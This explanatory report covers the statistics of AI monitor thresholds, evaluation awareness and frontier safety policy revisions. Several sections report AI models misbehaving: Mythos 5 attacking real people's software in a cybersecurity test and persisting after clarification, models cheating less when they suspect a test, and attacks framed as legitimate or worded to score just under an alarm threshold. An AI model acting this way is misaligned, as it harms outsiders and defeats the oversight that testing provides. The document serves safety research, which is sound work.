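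Li and colleagues randomly split the patients into three groups 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to adjust the risk estimates to the lower death rate, another 31 to set a conformal threshold with a 10% error limit, and the remaining 61 to test the resulting rule. The table gives the averages for a model based on clinical data.

| Rule | Cases sent to a doctor | Share of patients who died that the rule would have released |
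|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no adjustment | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, adjusted estimates | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The adjustment more than halved the doctors' work. Overall coverage, the share of patients whose true outcome was among those the rule allowed for, barely fell, from 91.7% to 91.0%. A hospital that watched only those two figures would have judged the adjustment a success and could have missed many errors among the patients who died. When 23% of patients die, a rule that is wrong about 10% of all patients can be wrong about 44% of those who die. Most calibration patients had survived, so survivors largely determined the single threshold.

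Separate thresholds fix this only if the calibration group contains enough deaths. A 10% limit requires at least nine, but the groups contained about seven on average. With fewer than nine, the rule releases nobody. When Li and colleagues enlarged the calibration group to 51, it usually contained enough deaths, but the rule still sent 85% of cases to a doctor.

The audit covers one small group of patients, and the 39% figure varied widely between splits. The adjustment made almost no difference on a second model, based on scans. With or without the adjustment, a single threshold on that model would have released about 41% of the patients who died. The result still supports calibrating on harmful and harmless cases separately. If harmful transcripts become rarer but look the same as before, a threshold calibrated on harmful cases alone keeps its miss rate and needs no correction.

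### Twenty-seven kinds of object

A new category is a harder problem than a change in prevalence. Thai and Nguyen studied it in industrial inspection, using 15 categories of object or material from the MVTec image collection and 12 from VisA. For each category, the alarm used only four normal images and went off when a new image looked more unusual than all four. If the normal images are exchangeable, a new normal image has a one in five chance of setting off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. With eight images, the rate should be one in nine, or 11.1%.

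Thai and Nguyen then altered the test images in four ways while leaving the calibration images clean. These are the false-alarm rates they measured:

| Change to the test images | MVTec, 4 images | MVTec, 8 images | VisA, 4 images | VisA, 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 21.9% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 9.8% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 34.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
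| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 10.4% |

With four images, noise raised the MVTec rate from 21% for unaltered images to 34%. The target was 20%, so noise caused most of the excess. The 34% is an average across 15 categories. Nine of them were above 20%, and the worst quarter were above 48%.

Adding more calibration images of the old kind didn't solve the problem. Doubling them cut the false-alarm rate under noise from 34.1% to 28.1%, but the ratio of that rate to the one expected under exchangeability rose from 1.7 to 2.5. A larger sample describes the old population more precisely, but that helps little once the population has changed.

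VisA's rates stayed below target throughout. Noise raised the scores of normal images by about 4% in the typical MVTec category but barely raised them in VisA. Thai and Nguyen don't know why the two collections responded differently, so an engineer would have had trouble predicting which one would need the margin.

Thai and Nguyen also tried to set a threshold for a new category by using normal images from other categories. They divided the other categories into three groups: one to put the scores on a common scale, one to propose thresholds, and one to certify them. This left only three or four categories for certification. They ran 960 configurations, varying the data, the number of images, the corruption and the error limit, and none produced a usable threshold.

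All 960 runs had the same shortage of categories, so they amount to one finding. Even with no false alarms, the lowest 95% upper limit that three categories can support is 63%, and with four it is 53%. A limit of 20% requires at least 14 categories by the same arithmetic as for clean transcripts, and at least 60 by the more cautious formula that Thai and Nguyen used. Dividing the categories differently would have left at most 13 for certification.

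Counting images instead of categories gave between 72 and 191 units and usable thresholds in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the collections. If the images are independent, those thresholds come with a valid limit for new images of the same mix of objects, but the limit doesn't cover a kind of object the system has never seen.

### The unit of evidence

Safety teams face the same choice of unit when they write test attacks, since they can count each rewording or each kind of attack. Suppose a team stages 200 harmful transcripts, with 20 rewordings of each of ten kinds of attack, and the monitor catches them all. If the next attack will be another rewording of one of the ten, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1.5%. If it will be a new kind, the team has only ten observations and the limit is 26%. Even the 26% limit assumes that the ten are a random sample of the kinds of attack that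 will occur, when they are probably just the ones the team thought of.

Survey statisticians have a formula for estimating an average from clustered cases like these. If each kind has m rewordings, and ρ is the correlation between results within a kind, then n transcripts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 200 transcripts are worth about 69. With 0.5 they are worth 19, fewer than the team's original 20 if those were independent. If every rewording of an attack gets the same result, they are worth ten.

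Testing ten more kinds of attack, with one clean transcript each, would lower the limit for new kinds from 26% to 14%, but a thousand more rewordings of the old kinds would leave it at 26%. A language model can write rewordings overnight, so a team that reports only the number of transcripts will be tempted to produce more of them. The team should also report the number of kinds of attack.

The choice of examples also limits what a test of the monitor can show. The UK AI Security Institute built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and checked it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss other instances. This is more careful than assuming that the miss rate on those examples applies to every kind of cheating.

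### Borrowing strength from other cases

A team with too few cases can try to learn from related tasks that have plenty of data, as Fisch, Schuster and colleagues do in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021). For the monitor, these tasks might be kinds of harm that the company has studied for years. A program learns from some of the tasks how to predict the right threshold from a few examples. The researchers then measure its errors on other tasks and add a correction before using the program on the new task.

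In one test, the program had to sort images into ten unfamiliar categories after seeing 16 examples of each. It could list several categories for an image, as long as the list contained the right one 95% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction listed all ten every time, because 16 examples cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/17, or 5.9%. With the related tasks, the average list shrank to 3.8 categories and still contained the right one 95% of the time. In a similar test on relationships between people or things named in a sentence, the average list shrank from ten to 1.65.

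This works if the new task is exchangeable with the related ones. The guarantee is an average over tasks, so a monitor could satisfy it while catching nearly all harm of most kinds but very little of one kind. The correction for a 95% target also requires at least 19 calibration tasks, just as a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 transcripts. A company with five well-studied kinds of harm cannot guarantee more than 83%.

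Weighting keeps all of the team's own cases but counts some of them less. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of total variation distances, so giving small weights to old cases that differ from the new one lowers this limit. The team has to know which cases differ, and giving them less weight leaves it with less evidence. If it gives ten recent transcripts full weight and ten older ones a weight of 0.2, the total weight is 12 instead of 20. The lowest average miss rate it can guarantee, before any allowance for drift, then rises from 1/21 to 1/13, or 7.7%.

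Other weighting methods assume a particular kind of change, and a wrong assumption can be worse than no correction. Li and colleagues tried one that assumes only the death rate has changed, while patients who die look the same in both groups. It would have released 84.5% of the patients who died when used with the scan-based model, and it sent everybody to a doctor when used with the clinical model.

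Synthetic cases help only if the monitor scores simulated attacks much as it would score real ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked models to tell its transcripts from records of real use. When the simulated tasks were ordinary, the models did little better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models still identified simulated opportunities for sabotage as tests. This is a problem for a team short of harmful cases, because they are harder to simulate convincingly than ordinary work, which the team already has plenty of.

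A Bayesian prior can also carry over experience from other kinds of harm. Suppose the monitor has missed about 5% of each kind studied so far, and the team expresses this as a Beta(1, 19) prior, with a mean of 5%. After 20 clean cases of a new kind, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 7.4%, compared with 13.3% with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Using the Beta(1, 19) prior instead has the same effect as adding 18 unobserved clean cases to the 20 observed.

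The gain depends on how good the prior is, and this one gives a chance of about two in a million that the monitor misses more than half of the new kind of harm. The monitor that scores each action separately may miss nearly every slow theft, a possibility that a team with this prior would have almost ruled out before examining any cases. A better prior would give a chance of perhaps one in ten that the monitor cannot detect a new kind of harm at all.

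### People who adapt to the threshold

The changes considered so far were unrelated to the threshold, but an attacker changes cases because of it. Suppose someone finds a way to word an agent's instructions so that the resulting transcript scores 59, one point below the alarm threshold. If one in ten harmful transcripts then copies that wording, and the monitor misses 5% of the others, its overall miss rate rises to 14.5%. If half copy it, the rate is 52.5%. The total variation bound still holds, but if every attacker switches to wordings that were almost unknown before, the distance is close to 100 percentage points, which makes the bound useless.

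*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) offers guarantees that hold when people alter their inputs in response to a rule. These seem best suited to limited and fairly predictable changes, such as students rewording a chemistry question after a refusal. Someone seeking help with a pathogen has no reason to stay within the changes that a company modelled.

A margin works better here, but it only delays the attacker. Someone who can see which attempts succeed will eventually get past an alarm set at 50 instead of 60, but will need more attempts, which may give the company a chance to notice. The company can slow the search further by hiding the scores and suspending accounts after repeated alarms, and neither measure depends on choosing the right threshold.

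### Models that suspect a test

A developer tests a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, the test runs and later runs aren't exchangeable, and running more tests doesn't change that.

Souly and colleagues (April 2026) counted how often models mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of scenarios without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. In December the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). According to a Chinese news article on the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. The tests were different, so the increase isn't a clean measure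 of the trend, but developers can no longer treat such suspicion as rare.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a threshold only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs with a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

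If the figures are about right, though, a clean test record is much weaker evidence than it seems. A model that cheats in 34% of runs has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of completing 20 independent runs without cheating, so a developer who saw 20 clean runs would confidently rule that rate out. But if the model recognised the test and cheated in only 7% of runs, it would produce 20 clean ones 23% of the time.

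Anthropic looked inside its models for this effect and, in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure for three other models was 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't report how much those choices changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct a test score.

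The direction is uncertain, because a model may also behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

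Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. A clean record from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

### Putting a margin inside a guarantee

The evidence best supports guarantees where cases are plentiful and the population changes slowly. In practice, these conditions hold mostly for false alarms. The evidence favours margins for new kinds of harm, determined attackers and models that recognise tests.

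Margins are also preferable for capability thresholds because successive models are not exchangeable. If they were, five successive models would have only a 1 in 120 chance of scoring in rising order on a test, yet developers expect that result because they build each model to be better than the last. A threshold based on the ranks of earlier models' scores would therefore have no valid error rate for the next model.

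For misses by a monitor, the team can decide how much drift to allow for and subtract that from the miss rate it will tolerate. If it tolerates an average miss rate of 15% and allows eight percentage points for drift, it calibrates to 7%. Its 20 transcripts are enough for that if it sets the alarm threshold at the lowest score among them. If it tolerates only 10% with the same allowance for drift, it has to calibrate to 2%, which takes 49 transcripts.

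The eight-point allowance is an expert judgement, but the team stated it in the same units as the miss rate, so anyone who disagrees can substitute another number and see how the threshold changes. If the monitor never catches a new kind of theft, the allowance covers it only while such thefts make up no more than about 8% of harmful transcripts.

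## How much does one failure tell?

Some thefts can fall within the allowance for drift, so the monitor never catches them, but the team can't tell from a single miss whether its monitor has this problem. The agent that scored 41 may be one of the few that even a sound monitor misses. Or the monitor may be unable to recognise slow theft, in which case it will miss the next one too. People who favour retuning treat the miss as bad luck until more accumulate, while those who favour a design review assume the monitor is flawed until someone has explained the miss.

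### The count by itself

Suppose the team had drawn all 21 harmful transcripts at random, and the monitor missed one of them with the alarm set at 60. The miss raises the 95% upper limit on the miss rate (from the Clopper-Pearson interval) from about 14% to about 21%. The corresponding lower limit is 0.24%, because a monitor that misses one harmful transcript in 400 would miss at least one in 21 about 5% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about one in 400 to about one in five.

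To learn more, the team has to say what results it would expect from a sound design and from a flawed one. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound design misses 1% of harmful transcripts and a flawed one misses 10%. The team initially puts the probability of a flaw at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. It then checks 20 new harmful transcripts, found without regard to their scores, and the monitor misses one.

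- If the design is sound, the chance of exactly one miss is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5%.
- If it is flawed, the chance is 20 × 0.10 × 0.90¹⁹, or 27.0%.

The miss is ten times as likely with the flaw as without it, but each of the 19 catches is slightly less likely, so the full result is only 1.64 times as likely with the flaw. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of the flaw by this ratio, which gives 0.18 to 1, a probability of about 15%.

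| Misses in 20 new cases | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 96% |

This calculation depends on the 19 catches, which the team in the example doesn't have. A reviewer found the slow theft by accident, and the team knows only about the catches that came from the monitor's own alarms. If the reviewer was equally likely to stumble on any given miss, the discovery is ten times as likely with a monitor that misses ten times as much. The probability of the flaw then rises from 10% to 53%. A miss found by chance is therefore stronger evidence of the flaw than one found in a planned check of 20 cases.

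Even a 15% chance of a flaw can justify a review. If the review would find the flaw, it is worth doing when the flaw would cause more than about 6.5 times the review's cost in damage.

### How far below the threshold

In the calculation so far, a miss that scores 41 counts the same as one that scores 59. But if the monitor is sound, most of its misses should score just below the threshold, because they are ordinary harmful transcripts that scored a little lower than usual. If it can't recognise slow theft, its misses should score far lower because they look like routine work.

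Suppose 2% of a sound monitor's misses score 45 or less, compared with 80% of a flawed one's. A miss at 41 is then 40 times as likely if the monitor is flawed, and this evidence adds to the evidence from the count. In the planned check of 20 cases, it raises the odds of the flaw from 0.18 to 7.3, a probability of about 88%. A miss at 58 would instead lower the probability to under 4%, which is less than the team started with, because a sound monitor's misses should be near misses.

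The ratio of 40 is illustrative, like the other figures, and the probability depends heavily on it. The probability is 48% with a ratio of 5, and 40% with a ratio of 40 but a starting probability of 1%.

Choosing the ratio after reading the transcript can also mislead the team, because every missed case is odd in some way. The agent may have been working at night, or in Portuguese, or with a tool that nobody else uses. Anyone looking for a feature that would be rare among a sound monitor's misses will always find one. The team should write down beforehand what ordinary misses ought to look like, for example that nearly all of them should score above 45.

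A quick check is to run the monitor on the same transcript ten more times. If the scores range from 41 to 70, another run might well have set off the alarm. If they all fall between 38 and 44, the monitor consistently scores this theft as harmless, and the team needs to find out why.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

For any monitor, the team can plot a curve with the share of harmless transcripts flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful ones caught on the vertical axis. Each threshold is a point on the curve. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along this curve, so it either catches more harm and raises more false alarms, or does less of both. To catch more harm with the same number of false alarms, the team has to shift the curve itself by improving the scorer or widening coverage.

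Whether a lower threshold can fix a failure depends on how many harmless transcripts score as high as the missed one. The company in the example has 10,000 harmless transcripts a month, of which 1% score 60 or more and 8% score 41 or more. Suppose also that 25% score 30 or more and 50% score 20 or more. Finally, suppose that slow thefts get the same scores as routine work and that a review takes ten minutes.

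| Alarm threshold | False alarms a month | Hours of review | Ordinary harm caught | Slow thefts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 17 | 95% | 1% |
| 41 | 800 | 133 | 98% | 8% |
| 30 | 2,500 | 417 | 99% | 25% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 833 | 99.5% | 50% |

A threshold of 41 would keep one reviewer busy for most of the month. If the next thief copies the data in smaller pieces and scores 30, lowering the threshold to catch that theft would require two or three full-time reviewers, and the monitor would still miss three quarters of slow thefts. For a chatbot, a lower threshold affects users, because more of their harmless requests are refused. If a quarter of ordinary requests score at least as high as a dangerous one, a company with a million harmless conversations a day would have to refuse 250,000 of them to block it.

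Now suppose the team adds a count of how many customer records an agent reads over a whole task, and 90% of slow thefts exceed some limit but only 0.3% of harmless tasks do. Flagging tasks above that limit would add at most 30 false alarms a month, while lowering the existing threshold enough to catch 90% of slow thefts would produce about 9,000. Wider coverage instead raises the top of the curve, because no threshold can catch harm outside what the monitor covers.

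Before lowering a threshold, the team should look up the false-alarm rate at the missed case's score. If that rate is unworkable, retuning can't fix the failure. But a workable rate doesn't show that retuning is enough, because the team could handle 800 false alarms a month and still have a monitor that barely detects slow theft.

### How much testing after a repair?

Engineers who test safety-critical software usually have to remove every fault they find, so after a failure they repair the program and test it again. One proposal for deciding the length of the second test was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that this isn't always cautious, even though it gives no credit for the trouble-free running before the failure. They proposed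 Bayesian rules instead.

This is because a restart discards earlier misses as well as earlier successes. Suppose the team wants to be 95% sure that its monitor misses at most 15% of harmful transcripts, and begins by treating all miss rates as equally likely. The team needs 18 cases with no misses. If there is one miss and the team assumes that the repair achieved nothing, it needs 29 cases in total, including the miss. With two misses, it needs 39.

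| When the miss occurs | Clean cases still needed if the test restarts | Clean cases still needed if every case counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd case | 18 | 26 |
| 11th case | 18 | 18 |
| 17th case | 18 | 12 |

Restarting the test after an early miss discards evidence that the miss rate may be high. If the miss comes late, a restart requires more clean cases than necessary. For example, a team with one miss in 21 random cases would need only eight more clean ones to get back to its 15% limit.

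Counting every case is cautious as long as the repair did no harm. But rewriting a monitor's prompt can easily make it worse at something else, and its earlier catches are then weak evidence of how well it works now.

Even a repair that certainly helped can mislead a team that keeps its old beliefs about the monitor. Suppose the old monitor was equally likely to be perfect or to miss half of all harm, and the repair means that the bad version now misses only 10%. After 20 clean cases, a team still using its old beliefs would put the chance of having the bad version at about one in a million. The correct figure is 11%, because the repaired bad version is much harder to tell from a perfect one.

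All these counts assume that cases are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) instead include doubt about independence in the calculation, and apply the result to a safety system at a nuclear power plant. Their limits cover only tests without a failure. A team whose cases may share causes can therefore use them for a run without failures after the repair, but not for the run that contained the miss.

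### Betting that something has changed

A team that keeps receiving new cases may prefer a running test of whether it should still trust the old calibration. Vovk and colleagues proposed conformal test martingales for this purpose in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021). The team starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that new cases differ from old ones. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so a team that reaches 20 has good evidence of a change.

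Suppose the team starts with its 20 harmful transcripts and bets that new ones will score low. Each new score that ranks in the lowest fifth multiplies the team's money by 2.5, and any other score multiplies it by 0.625. The bet is fair because 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.

| New score | Rank from the lowest | Money after the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 of 21 | 2.5 |
| 88 | 15 of 22 | 1.6 |
| 52 | 2 of 23 | 3.9 |
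| 47 | 2 of 24 | 9.8 |
| 79 | 12 of 25 | 6.1 |
| 44 | 2 of 26 | 15.3 |
| 58 | 5 of 27 | 38.1 |

The first miss barely matters, and the team passes 20 at the seventh case. The team can check after every case without weakening the guarantee, which isn't true of an ordinary significance test.

In one example, Vovk and colleagues trained a program to predict the quality of white wines and then gave it red ones. The money began to climb sharply soon after the switch and reached about 10⁷⁰. It grew fastest with the type of model whose accuracy had suffered most, which is useful because that model most needed retraining. The money grew much more slowly with some other measures of how unusual a wine was.

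A single failure provides very little evidence under this method, though. The method uses only ranks, so the lowest of 21 scores counts the same whether it is 41 or 62, and under exchangeability a new case ranks lowest one time in 21. Even a team that bet everything on that rank could multiply its money by at most 21. The factor of 40 in the earlier example came from how far the score fell below the threshold, which ranks don't record. The method also detects only changes. If slow thefts have always made up the same share of harm, old and new cases are exchangeable, and the money has no tendency to grow however many thefts the monitor misses.

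Ten ordinary cases in a row would reduce the team's money to under 1% of what it was, and a real change would then take far longer to show. The team can top the money back up to one unit whenever it falls below that, but it then gives up the 1-in-20 guarantee and has to control how often false alerts occur instead. Older methods such as CUSUM (1954) also accumulate evidence and reset. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that the standard versions of these methods make very strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, but a team rarely knows what the next change will look like.

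### Replaying one incident

A team can rerun the failure it has instead of waiting for more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project in July 2026.

Even before the replays, the institute had evidence from more than one run. AISI's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of the same challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of those to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%, so the behaviour was not a fluke, but the count doesn't explain why it happened. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some runs had instructions that mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, so the test was partly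 at fault. Mythos 5 had also described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. If it had honestly misunderstood, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the project's maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet connection was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 for each model. Separately, they asked the models whether an attack would hurt anyone.

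After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and outside its task. Yet it kept attacking in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. The misunderstanding can't fully explain the behaviour, which persisted after the model could state the facts correctly.

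Anthropic ran its own replays of the same transcript, and the point at which they started turned out to matter a great deal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) gives the rates:

| Where the replay started | What Mythos 5 did | Unedited | Edited to point out the real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Began the attack | 83% | 13% |
| During the attack | Stopped on its own | 2% | 5% |

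Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, which fits the institute's result because its replays began when the model was already about to submit the code. Together, the two studies suggest that one possible repair, a reminder that real people may be affected, could help a great deal if the model considers it while still choosing a plan but would do almost nothing later.

The 83% rate applies only to replays started from points on the way to an attack that really happened, and most of Mythos 5's 43 runs included no unsanctioned action at all. Like rewordings of a single attack, 225 replays of one incident show how robust that failure is, but not how often others like it occur. Anthropic also acknowledges that a Claude model made up the results of the actions, that other models had to continue from Mythos 5's work instead of their own, and that the company couldn't check all of the automatic grading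 by hand.

To find out how general the problem was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran each model on each challenge two to five times. They counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task.

| Company | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
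| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A fault that appears in six of eight models, from two companies, is unlikely to be a chance failure of one model. The other two models both had a rate of zero, but for different reasons, so a team that looked only at the rates would treat them alike. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

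Nobody can yet say how much of the fall from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models is real. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while the institute points out that the newer models are much more likely to suspect that their alignment is being tested than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

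In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. If a monitor gives an attack a low score because the attacker has presented it as legitimate, the same thing will happen again. Lowering the threshold would then mostly add false alarms from honest agents that explain their actions in the same way.

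The team with the missed transcript can run a similar experiment far more easily, because its monitor only has to read text. It could keep the size of the theft fixed, vary the number of pieces from one to a hundred, and write 25 versions for each number. If the average score falls steadily from 85 to 20 as the pieces get smaller, the team has found the flaw and no longer needs to guess at ratios like 40. If 24 of the 25 versions with the original number of pieces score above 60, the missed transcript's score of 41 was probably bad luck.

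## Do revised thresholds become more lenient?

When a team learns why its monitor missed a theft, it often changes the threshold, and everyone who relies on the monitor must then decide whether to trust the change. The same problem arises when AI developers revise their capability thresholds. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024.

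These revisions can be read charitably as learning. The people who wrote the first thresholds had never seen a dangerously capable model, so some of their guesses were bound to be wrong. For example, Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company later thought those safeguards were unnecessary at the level of capability it had first considered. In October 2024, it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to further tests.

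A suspicious interpretation is that companies loosen a threshold when a model gets close to it. This can happen without anyone lying, because choosing a definition after seeing the results makes a pass more likely, just as giving a weak monitor several attempts at a test does. If five defensible definitions each have an independent 20% chance of passing a dangerous model as safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will.

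The direction of the changes doesn't show which reading is right, because a company that revises its thresholds in good faith will also tend to make them more lenient. Suppose a company has ten thresholds, five too low and five too high. It learns that a threshold is too low when a model crosses it and proves harmless, which might happen for four of the five. It learns that a threshold is too high only when a model below it does harm, which might happen for one. If the company corrects every error it finds, four of its five revisions will make the rules more lenient and all five will be justified, but it will still have four thresholds that are too high and only one that is too low.

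### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed more than most:

| Version | In force from | Threshold | What Anthropic undertook to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
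| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue listed security and monitoring goals, and publish risk reports with outside review |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation | The same |

Version 2.2 also had a higher threshold, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that "two years in one" was already Anthropic's working definition of that higher threshold. So in February 2026 the company removed the lower threshold, along with the promise of a written case when a model reached it, but didn't raise the higher one.

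The timing looks bad because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier the same month, after struggling to rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold and finally relying on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic would no longer have to rule this out for its next model.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic presents the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. The main reason it gives is a collective-action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. The argument explains why a company might not want to pause alone, but it is a weaker reason for removing a threshold that required a written analysis, because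 a company can write that analysis whatever its competitors do.

Another part of the policy still serves some of the lower threshold's purpose. Version 3.0 added a category for models that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work, for instance by manipulating how it trains their successors. Anthropic commits to reporting on these models' abilities and the level of risk, but it no longer promises to show that the risk is acceptable.

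The move from version 3.0 to 3.4 is harder to classify. Anthropic measures progress by multiplying gains in computing power by gains in efficiency. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, progress is ninefold, and doubling the pace means 81-fold progress in a year (9 × 9). The baseline in version 3.4 is the fastest extended period of progress without much help from AI, which will generally be at least as demanding as the average for 2018–2024. But a doubling counts whether it is expected or observed.

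Anthropic also settled a question that had come up in its discussions by deciding that the threshold doesn't apply when AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace (two threefold gains a year instead of one), but overall progress hasn't accelerated. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but it means that AI could be doing a large part of the research before the threshold takes effect.

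A revision can also be stricter in one way and looser in another. In version 3.0, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 lowers the required harm to consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is a harder test than giving significant help. Whether the new threshold covers more models or fewer depends on which of the two abilities models acquire first.

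Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they are less concerned than others about losing the promise, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely and partly because version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. They prefer an honest policy to a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, although it still largely assesses its own work.

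### The cost of declaring a threshold reached

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also rewrote the policy because the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Reaching one would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The earlier formula for weighing misses against false alarms shows how strong this incentive can be. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, strong safeguards are worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. But a company bears only part of the cost of a catastrophe. If M is the full cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and s the share of M that falls on the company, the company gains from acting only when

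p > F / (F + sM).

When s is one tenth, the level rises from 1% to about 9%. If the threshold also requires a pause that makes a false alarm ten times as harmful, the level rises to about 50%. A commitment meant to be stricter can therefore lead a company to demand much stronger evidence before it acts.

One remedy is to reduce the consequences of declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did. Its staff can now report a crossing without stopping the company's work, but the threshold then offers less protection. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would provoke the same public reaction as a pause. The other remedy, which Anthropic would prefer, is to have someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

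Anthropic still has some of its old incentive to narrow the research-automation threshold, because a narrower threshold would postpone two obligations. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic also has a clear lead over its competitors, it has promised to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also get an outside review of any risk report on a highly capable model if the public version leaves out important information.

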